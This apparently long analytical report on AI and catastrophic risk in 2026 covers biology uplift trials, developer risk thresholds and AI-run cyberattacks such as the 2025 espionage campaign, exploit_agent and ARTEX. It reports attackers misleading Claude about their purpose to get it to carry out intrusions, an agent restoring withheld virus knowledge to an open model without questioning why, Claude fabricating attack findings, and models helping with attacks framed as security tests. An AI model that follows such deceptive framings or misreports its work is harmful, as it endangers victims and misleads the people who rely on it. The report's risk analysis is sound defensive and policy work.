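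Other features of the trial made the work easier than an attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials without arousing suspicion. The cloning task was simpler than real cloning work often is, and nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. Both groups had these advantages, so the effect on the overall success rate is clearer than the effect on the difference between the groups. A model might also have helped participants buy equipment or set up a laboratory, which the trial did not test.

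### Repeating the trial

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The closest work is the comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues, who tested how accurate a newer model's advice was but did not ask novices to act on it. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial, and Righetti wants such studies every six months.

Finding people who can run such a study seems to be a bigger obstacle than money. The first one took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which Righetti considers comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, and adding another model would cost little once the participants were in place.

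The internet group's low success rate also affects how many people a repeat of the trial would need. With about 76 people in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points in the share who complete the core sequence. To detect a doubling from 6.6%, they would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group, or tasks that more novices can finish.

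## 2026: biological risk from expert users, AI agents and open models

The 2025 laboratory trial found that AI gave novices at most a modest benefit, partly because they could not tell when a model was wrong. Trained biologists can often spot such errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that when specialists and non-specialists tested a 2026 model, those who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while the others carried the errors into their plans.

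Chan and colleagues expect scientists from neighbouring fields to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and specialists to use it mainly to work faster and troubleshoot. AI may improve a state laboratory's work by only a small percentage, but that could matter more than a large improvement by an amateur, because the state already has the staff and equipment.

Experts are much rarer than novices, but they are more likely to succeed without AI. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of 1,000 trained virologists from 20% to 40%, and that of 100,000 novices from 0.1% to 0.2%. Then 200 more virologists could succeed, but only 100 more novices.

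### Trials with biologists

Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Those with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic ran the trial to check the model against its Level 4 threshold, which at the time concerned help to state weapons programmes.

A later trial with 33 participants tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 7 April introduced as the company's most capable model to date. People with the model earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for people with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but graders judged no plan fully viable.

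The second result is a 1.73-fold gain, smaller than the 1.97-fold gain with the older model, but the newer model was not necessarily less helpful. Ratios are a poor way to rank models when the internet-only groups in different trials have different scores. If that group scores 0.37, even perfect plans from the AI group would produce a ratio of only 2.7.

The number of critical failures in a plan is closer to what matters for safety. According to *Section 2*, plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, which suggests that differences of about one failure may be chance.

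If critical failures occur independently, an average of 6.6 per plan means that about one plan in 735 would have none. With an average of 4.3, about one in 74 would have none, and with an average of 2, about one in seven. The independence assumption is crude, because a careful biologist will make fewer mistakes throughout a plan. Even so, the calculation suggests that steady improvement could cause a quite sudden rise in the share of plans that work.

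Anthropic's exercises with its later models are harder to interpret. For Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, the company asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, the score for a model that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights that few experts in the world could provide.

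In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other teams. Anthropic and the consultancy that ran the exercise concluded that the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

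Five teams are too few to support a strong conclusion. Even if both specialist teams had beaten the other three, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten. All the teams had AI, so the exercise could not show how large the gap would have been without it. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but people are not always good judges of this, as the novices' shifting opinions in the 2025 trial suggest.

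The tests of Mythos 5.2 in November used similar 16-hour exercises, including one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but it overrated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

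All these exercises ended with a written plan. As of May 2026, no published trial had measured how much AI helps experts in a wet lab, and none appears to have come out since. This is a serious gap. A lack of practical skills held the novices back, but experts have those skills and may be able to turn more of a model's advice into results.

### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers known types of weapon and closely follows the ASL-3 threshold of 2025. A model reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

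Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September 2026, places it above the lower risk threshold and below the higher one. Placing it above the lower threshold is still a precaution, as it was for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic is not fully confident that any model crosses that threshold.

It places Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 below the higher threshold. It justified the decision on 5.1 by saying that the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. These weaknesses are real obstacles to inventing a weapon, but they are hard to measure. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, criticises the decision for depending on exercises with human participants.

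In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes, and it warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In June it said its judgement about Claude Mythos 5 was much less clear than its judgements about earlier models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the novel-weapons threshold among its policy changes. The new wording may be better, but changing a threshold as models approach it makes decisions about different models harder to compare.

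The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but asked what result would have persuaded Anthropic that it had. Each new model does slightly better, and each time the company decides the improvement is not enough. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way round the remaining weaknesses and the models' abilities will suddenly improve. He is not convinced that these tests would detect this in advance.

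This seems to be the most important criticism of the 2026 decisions. The teams in these exercises have about two days and use the model largely as supplied. Someone who spends months learning to correct its typical errors could get much more out of the same model, and the company would have no new release to test. Anthropic could partly answer the criticism by stating beforehand which scores would cross the threshold.

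Mowshowitz also found Anthropic's safeguards inconsistent. Anthropic releases its most powerful models in two versions, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users, and Fable has the stricter filters. In *Claude Opus 5*, he noted that Opus 5 seemed slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology but had lighter biological safeguards than Fable, and asked why Fable needed heavier ones.

The test scores don't show which model is better. Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56% on the original version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but after Anthropic updated how it runs the test, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. The choice of safeguards should not depend on such a small difference. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable.

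### Agents that use biological software

Biosecurity researchers used to divide the danger from AI into two kinds. Chatbots would "raise the floor" by explaining biology to beginners, while specialised models trained on proteins or genomes would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026) argues that AI agents blur this division.

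A specialised model is usually research software. The user has to install it, format the data, write code to run it and interpret the output. An agent can now do much of this, so people with less training can use tools that once required a computational biologist. Experts can use agents to generate and compare far more designs than they could alone. Agents may also help people alter the tools or build new ones.

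Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on an open-weight genome model whose developers had deliberately left certain viruses out of its training data. In one weekend, the agent did most of the work of partly restoring the missing knowledge, and it never refused or asked about the purpose.

The demonstration is only suggestive because it was a single attempt by someone who already knew how to train AI models, and it built on other researchers' published code. The altered model's improvement on viruses held back for testing was not statistically significant. Other public models were already better at such tasks, so Righetti and colleagues think the result itself added little or no danger. But it shows that leaving data out of an open model's training is a weak safeguard if an agent can put the data back.

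A shortage of data may limit what agents can achieve. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein shapes, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect. If a dangerous capability depends on measurements that nobody has made, better coding will not supply them. Righetti and colleagues consider data a strong bottleneck but are unsure how widely this applies across biology.

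They therefore want to tighten control over new data on dangerous pathogens and require companies that make DNA to screen orders. These checks would still work if an agent had defeated the software's safeguards. More than 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests before release, but the makers of the specialised tools carried them out for fewer than 2.5% of models.

Automation may also reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe AI agents that controlled a two-armed robot and grew cells about as well as people do by hand. In another project, a language model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. An attacker would still need access to such a robot, so the companies and universities that own them could also check what people are making.

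### What AI has designed

In the most striking achievement so far, researchers used two genome models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that are harmless to people. They used a small, well-studied phage as the template. When they built and tested the designs, 16 produced viable phages whose genomes differed substantially from known sequences.

That is a large advance on designing a single protein, because all the parts of a virus have to work together. It is still far from designing a human pathogen. The template was a simple virus, and another group found that one of the models produced viable phages only when they closely resembled known ones. To cause an epidemic, a virus would need to reproduce in human cells, spread between people and withstand the immune system, and a new sequence does not guarantee any of these.

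Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen and experiments had confirmed that it worked. This is only partly reassuring, because responsible scientists would avoid the experiment and a weapons programme would not publish it. The lack of published examples is therefore weaker evidence of the technology's limits than the phage result is of its direction.

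### Open-weight models and a first incident

The Belfer Center's 2026 paper on AI-enabled terrorism, which Stephen Casper co-wrote, argues that a first incident would probably come from an open-weight or poorly safeguarded model. A model can be good enough for an attack without being the best available. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on private computers also avoids a commercial service's filters and the risk of losing the account or attracting police attention.

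How soon this matters depends on how far open models lag behind. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the lag is six months to a year. If so, an open model comparable to Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. The estimate is for general ability, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

Open models have nearly caught up with closed ones on written virology questions. The best open-weight model in a comparison by the AI company Reflection scored 56.4% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, one percentage point below Mythos Preview's score on the whole test. The comparison is only rough because the whole test also includes questions with images.

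There are reasonable objections to the Belfer argument. Many attackers are not careful planners and may use the popular chatbot they already have. If a task is so hard that only the best model can help, a determined group may prefer to work on getting round that model's safeguards. The argument is stronger for known weapons, where a somewhat older model may be enough, than for new ones.

### The Beam trial

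Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, its developer has to judge its safety before release. Developers often assess marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Reflection did this for Beam, its first open-weight model, and described the decision in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. It recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave Beam to ten and Kimi K3 to the other ten. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, using only the model they were given. An expert checked each plan for 14 necessary elements and assessed how far it progressed through the required stages.

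The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but only two of the ten people with Kimi and one of the ten with Beam scored any points. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been 1.1. Even if the models were equally useful, at least two of the three scorers would be in the Kimi group half the time by chance.

Reflection concluded that neither model offered novices material uplift. The trial cannot establish that, because it had no comparison group using only the internet. It also included too few people to rule out that a worrying minority would score well. One of the ten Kimi users scored high, so the true share of such people who would score that well could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

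Beam's low scores may also partly reflect refusals. In a separate test, it refused 63% of requests related to catastrophic biological harm, and it refused dangerous biology requests overall far more often than Kimi K3 did. This is an advantage for ordinary users, but someone who downloads the model can train the refusals away. A more demanding test would have used a version of Beam with the refusals removed.

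The other evidence fits Reflection's judgement better. Beam came eighth of 13 open-weight models on general molecular biology and tied for third on the virology questions. It came first on questions about dangerous human pathogens, scoring 61% against an expert reference score of 31%, but four other models scored within one percentage point of it. Its release therefore probably added little to what was already available.

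Judging the marginal risk of each release separately can miss a large cumulative increase. If ten successive open models each raised an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the one before, each developer could fairly call its own contribution small, but the ten models together would raise the chance by 63%. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2025 by counting cumulative progress. Developers of open models could avoid it by also comparing the risk from each release with the risk at a fixed date, such as the start of 2023.

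### Signs of intent

Around June 2026, several AI chief executives signed an open letter on AI and biological weapons. The letter is evidence that they take the danger seriously, or want people to think so, but it is not evidence of whether anyone intends to attack.

The biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report are borderline research requests that could come from a scientist with a legitimate project or from someone planning harm. Vaccine researchers need to know how viruses infect cells and evade immunity, but so would someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. A scientist may not give a reason for asking, since a colleague wouldn't need one, and an attacker can invent a convincing reason.

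Even a good warning sign produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare, so the number of suspicious requests is a poor estimate of the number of plots. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model advanced questions about dangerous viruses and five of them intend harm. If a suspicious pattern appears in the conversations of 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else, the company will flag about 1,000 people, of whom four or five are attackers.

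Developers can verify who users are instead of trying to infer their motives. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a less powerful model, but organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme for the life sciences. Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. Verification makes it harder for outsiders to use the strongest model, but it offers little protection against a malicious scientist at an approved laboratory.

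Companies can also report only what they can see. Anthropic can study conversations on its own service, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. If the Belfer argument is right, the most dangerous requests are likely to be missing from reports like Anthropic's.

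## September 2025 to November 2026: AI in real cyberattacks

The evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from tests, written plans and forecasts. For cyberattacks there are also real incidents, which show over time how much of an attack AI carries out and how much people still do. In September 2025, a group of spies had AI do most of the work but approved the important steps themselves. By November 2026, Google had found attackers whose system could turn a newly published software fix into an attack without a person operating it.

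### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims or give an exact number. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking.

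The attackers chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then did most of the work of breaking into the networks and finding, copying and sorting the data. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter account, Anthropic adds that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. In the hacking cases Anthropic had reported that summer, people had directed the work throughout.

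The percentage depends on what is counted. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, and gives times for two examples. In the first, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and get in, while a person spent two to ten minutes checking and approving. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. AI's share of the time spent on these two jobs was between 86% and 99%, but people made every decision to go ahead.

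The share matters because human time limits how many attacks a group can run. If AI does a share *s* of the work, each person can run 1/(1 − *s*) times as many attacks as before:

- at 80%, 5 times as many
- at 90%, 10 times as many
- at 99%, 100 times as many

The two ends of Anthropic's range therefore differ by a factor of two, and the last few percentage points matter much more than the first few. Once no human work remains, other things limit the number of attacks, such as the cost of running the models and the supply of poorly protected targets.

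In 2025 that point was still some way off, partly because Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers were unimpressed, mainly because they could not check Anthropic's account. According to CyberScoop, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as network addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told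 a US senator alarmed by the news that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want regulation shaped in their favour.

The complaint about evidence was fair. Only Anthropic had the records of what Claude did, so nobody outside the company could confirm the 80 to 90% figure, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in its model looking powerful. It did publish details that made the story less impressive, including Claude's fabrications. The day after publication, it also corrected its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second at its peak. The AI had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

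Beaumont also objected that the attackers used only familiar methods. Anthropic agreed that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools and that the code it wrote mostly connected those tools to Claude. But this does not contradict the claim about AI's share of the work, since an AI agent can do 90% of a job using familiar methods.

Some researchers doubted that agents could do what Anthropic had described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that others had found that agents still needed human input for tasks with many steps, and were not much more effective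 than hacking tools that had existed for decades. An outside laboratory could test these objections without access to Anthropic's records, and within seven months one had done so with a newer model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. The British government's AI Security Institute received early access and could compare the model with earlier ones, because it had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

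The first kind is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many steps in a row, so the institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to do it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

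A month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version took over the network in six of ten attempts. In three of ten, it also completed a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment and which the first version had failed. With so few attempts, the better result on the first network could be due to chance. The two versions had nine successes there in 20 attempts, and if they were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely.

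A modest gain in reliability can also produce such a jump. Suppose every step had the same independent chance of success and a single failure ended the attempt. A model would then need to get each step right 96.3% of the time to finish all 32 steps in three attempts out of ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish them in six out of ten.

The institute says its network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no staff or software defending it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network at the start. They concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the model was still improving when it reached its computing limit, so an attacker with more computing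 power might have got further.

These results answer the objection that agents cannot complete long attacks without help. They also make it more plausible that an older Claude model did 80 to 90% of the work in September 2025, though they do not prove it.

### A restricted model and a repair programme

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market and launched Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find flaws in important software so that the software's makers can fix them before attackers exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts the cost of the project at more than $100 million.

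Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. One of their arguments, which Epoch AI describes, is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions of disaster within weeks of release. It is weaker evidence about the longer-term danger, because attackers need time to build a new model into their tools, and a commercial service can refuse requests and ban users.

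The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, argued in *The AI Security Landscape* that Mythos Preview's abilities were roughly on trend. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on a demanding programming benchmark would reach 87% by early 2026. Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos Preview, which the paper describes as only slightly above the projection. The gap looks bigger when measured by failures, because the model failed 7% of tasks, about half the predicted 13%. Even an on-trend result is not reassuring if abilities are rising quickly, and Anthropic's own tests in 2025 had suggested that models' hacking abilities were doubling every six months.

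Keeping Mythos Preview off the market denied attackers less than it seemed to if GPT-5.5 was about as capable. The restriction mainly gave software makers a head start. Its value depends on how many flaws they fixed before attackers had comparable tools.

### Google's reports

Google's security analysts publish a report on attackers' use of AI every three months. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described mainly productivity gains, such as faster research on targets. In April, Sandra Joyce, who leads the group, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widespread (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*).

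By September, Google was describing a much larger role for AI. In one case from the second quarter of 2026, a criminal who had broken into a company's cloud service gave AI agents a set of instructions and had the agents steal thousands of passwords and other credentials from third parties. Planning, building and running the operation took less than six hours, and the agents solved problems as they arose without anyone stepping in. But Google said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

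Two months later, Google's analysts found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operators had left exposed. It monitored popular web applications for new fixes, worked out which flaw each fix had closed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that this was the first case the company had identified in which attackers automated this whole process and gained access to organisations. The server also held data stolen from victims. The operators seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

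Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, a short summary of the November report, stresses that this happened "all without human involvement". That is true of finding and exploiting the flaws, but someone built the system, connected it to several AI models and apparently picked the kind of target. A note in its configuration file calls it a "pilot". The published accounts do not say how many websites it broke into or how often it failed.

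Google treats fully autonomous attacks as still to come. It expects sophisticated ones within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. That deadline falls between mid-February and mid-May 2027. The prediction should be easier to check than most warnings about AI, although people could disagree about which attacks count as "sophisticated".

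Google may not have seen the first such case. In July, the security company Sysdig reported an apparent ransomware attack, called JadePuffer, that an AI agent had run from start to finish (Ankura, 2026). Ransomware locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. The two companies' claims are compatible, because each can report only on the attacks it sees, and exploit_agent worked out the flaws for itself. But "first" in these reports means the first that investigators have found, and the true share of attacks that run without people could be higher than is known.

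### ARTEX

ARTEX, a free tool that uses AI agents to test the security of computer networks, provides the clearest evidence of scale. A Chinese engineer released it in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by August. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that people "with minimal technical expertise" could use ARTEX to run complex operations against many targets at once, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

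In the FBI's fastest cases, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours, according to International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*.

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists the main campaigns:

| Attackers | Targets | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
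| A China-aligned group | More than 2,250 customers of the software company ConnectWise | At least 162 compromised |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| A gang in South Korea | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, seven suspects arrested |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |

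News reports of these attacks often confuse targets with victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says the ConnectWise attack gave access to more than 2,250 customers, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes attempted sign-ins. Huntress, a security company that looked for actual break-ins, gives the lower count of 162. For Vapor Panda, The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breached targets in 11 days, far more than the nine in the table. Both numbers come from the security company CrowdStrike, and the larger one may include systems that the group attacked with little success.

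On the lower counts, about 7% of the ConnectWise customers and 4 to 5% of Vapor Panda's targets were compromised. A 7% success rate would give two victims to a team that attacks 30 organisations by hand, but it gives more than 150 when there are 2,250 targets. An attacker who spends little human time on each target can therefore fail against most of them and still compromise many.

The evidence is also better than it was in 2025. The FBI, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Huntress and Amazon all reported on ARTEX from their own investigations, and the FBI published indicators of compromise, which Beaumont had noted were absent from Anthropic's report. The reports establish that AI agents did much of the work, but no one has published an estimate of their share comparable to Anthropic's 80 to 90%.

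ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one. They can choose Claude or GPT, but the FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. It attributed this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when a user presents an attack as a security test. The Belfer Center has similarly argued that attackers seeking biological weapons will pick a model that is good enough and does not refuse. Restricting the most powerful models does little to stop attackers who can use such a model.

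The ARTEX case also shows how hard it is to withdraw a tool. The developer, who denied responsibility for the crimes, took it down on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version kept spreading. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet.

The cost of running AI models still limits attackers, but some have shifted it to their victims. Google's security company Mandiant investigated several such cases in 2026. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped the intruders. Amazon observed an ARTEX operation that paid for itself by using stolen access to AI models to search for more access to steal.

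### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI also helps defenders find flaws, and Google found that published flaws and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. Zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a fix exists, rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. They then jumped to 22 in August, though a single month could be a fluke.

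Even if attackers use only a small, steady share of published flaws, defenders have more to deal with as the total grows. For example, if that share is 1.4% and the yearly total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of flaws attackers use rises from 700 to 1,400.

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until the software's maintainers write a fix and users install it. A project like Glasswing could find flaws much faster than maintainers fix them. If such a project reported 5,000 flaws in six months and maintainers fixed 200 in that time, the other 4,800 would take another 12 years at the same pace.

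Such a backlog would be less dangerous than it sounds. Maintainers would probably fix the most serious flaws first, and AI can also write fixes. Attackers do not automatically learn about a privately reported flaw, but they may find it themselves with another model. If they found just 2% of the 4,800 unrepaired flaws, they would have nearly 100 to use.

Google thinks AI is especially useful for attacking software flaws that already have a fix, because the fix and related documents show attackers where to look. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that a fix becomes public as soon as it is released but protects only people who have installed it. Suppose a million websites need an update, and every three days half of those still unprotected install it. If attackers take 12 days to write an exploit, about 62,500 sites will still be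 vulnerable when it is ready, compared with about 944,000 if AI writes it in six hours.

A repair programme that produces thousands of fixes will therefore start thousands of these races. Repairing the flaws is still better than leaving them for attackers to find, but the benefit depends on how quickly people install updates, which finding more flaws does not speed up.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

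A great many websites use the programming language PHP, so a serious flaw in it could expose many of them at once. Official fixes for two PHP flaws came out on 21 October 2026. From that day, anyone with an AI model could study them and try to write an exploit before website owners installed the fixes.

Google reported in mid-November that hundreds of supposed exploits, probably written by AI, had appeared online and did not work. Security staff had to check them while also looking for signs of real attacks. Help Net Security and NTN24 both describe this part of the report, and neither mentions a mass attack through the PHP flaws.

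Their silence does not prove that no such attack took place, because an intruder might go undetected for months. It also does not show that the danger was small. Website owners may have installed the fixes in time, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit in practice.

The many false exploits in the PHP case show that AI made it easy to produce something that looked like an attack, but not to produce one that worked. Claude had the same weakness in 2025, when it reported passwords that turned out to be useless. A system that tests its own exploits, as exploit_agent apparently did by launching them, can discard the failures without help. The PHP case is therefore weak evidence about what the best-organised attackers can do.

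### Known methods at greater speed

One reading of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 is that AI mostly helps attackers do what they already did. The other is that speed and scale are dangerous in themselves, even if every individual method is old.

Google's November report supports both. It found that attackers still broke in the same way, using stolen passwords and outdated software. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale. He concluded that defenders would have to use AI agents too.

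If the first reading is right, defences already exist, because the methods are known. The South Korean financial institutions in the FBI's alert lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After testing Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute recommended installing updates promptly, controlling access strictly and keeping good records. Agents also leave many traces. Google found that current tools "trade stealth for velocity", so an organisation that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing them, at least until the tools improve.

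However, these defences depend on people applying them everywhere and in time. The FBI found ARTEX particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as old services and supplier portals, which even a careful company may have forgotten. An alarm is also less useful if the intruder gains administrator privileges in three hours and the person who should respond is asleep.

A rise in attempts can also outweigh better protection. If defenders halve each attack's chance of success but attackers make ten times as many attempts, there will be five times as many victims. The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth about the number of break-ins, while the first is a better guide to how to respond and how bad a single break-in is likely to be. Costello thinks that well-resourced states keep an advantage in long, targeted operations, while AI makes ordinary crime easier.

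The reported harm from these campaigns is mainly stolen data and cleanup costs. None of the accounts mentions deaths, or losses near the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. But AI's growing share of the work matters because, for cyberattacks, the definition also requires a lack of meaningful human oversight. The spies of 2025 approved each break-in, so their campaign probably would not have met that condition, however much damage it did. A system like exploit_agent might meet it, and its attacks would then fall outside the definition only because they did too little harm.

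## From computer intrusion to physical harm

To kill many people, a cyberattacker would usually have to stop or misuse physical equipment. Such attacks are much rarer than thefts of data. Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection for industrial systems, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The security company Orange Cyberdefense tracked about 7,100 cases of cyber extortion that year, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times article from November 2026.

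The most expensive cyberattack so far was probably NotPetya, in which hackers linked to Russia targeted Ukraine in 2017 with malicious software that spread to other countries. It did about $10 billion of damage, while some researchers set the threshold for catastrophe at $100 billion. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead, a researcher at GovAI, cites the record of past cyberattacks as one reason to be fairly calm about the AI models available when he wrote. That record is useful, but most of it dates from before attackers had capable AI agents.

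### What protects a power station or a waterworks

Companies often keep operational technology on a separate network from their office computers. Someone who steals an office worker's password may then be able to read the company's email but not open a valve. The separation is seldom complete, because managers want live readings from the plant and contractors want to make repairs remotely.

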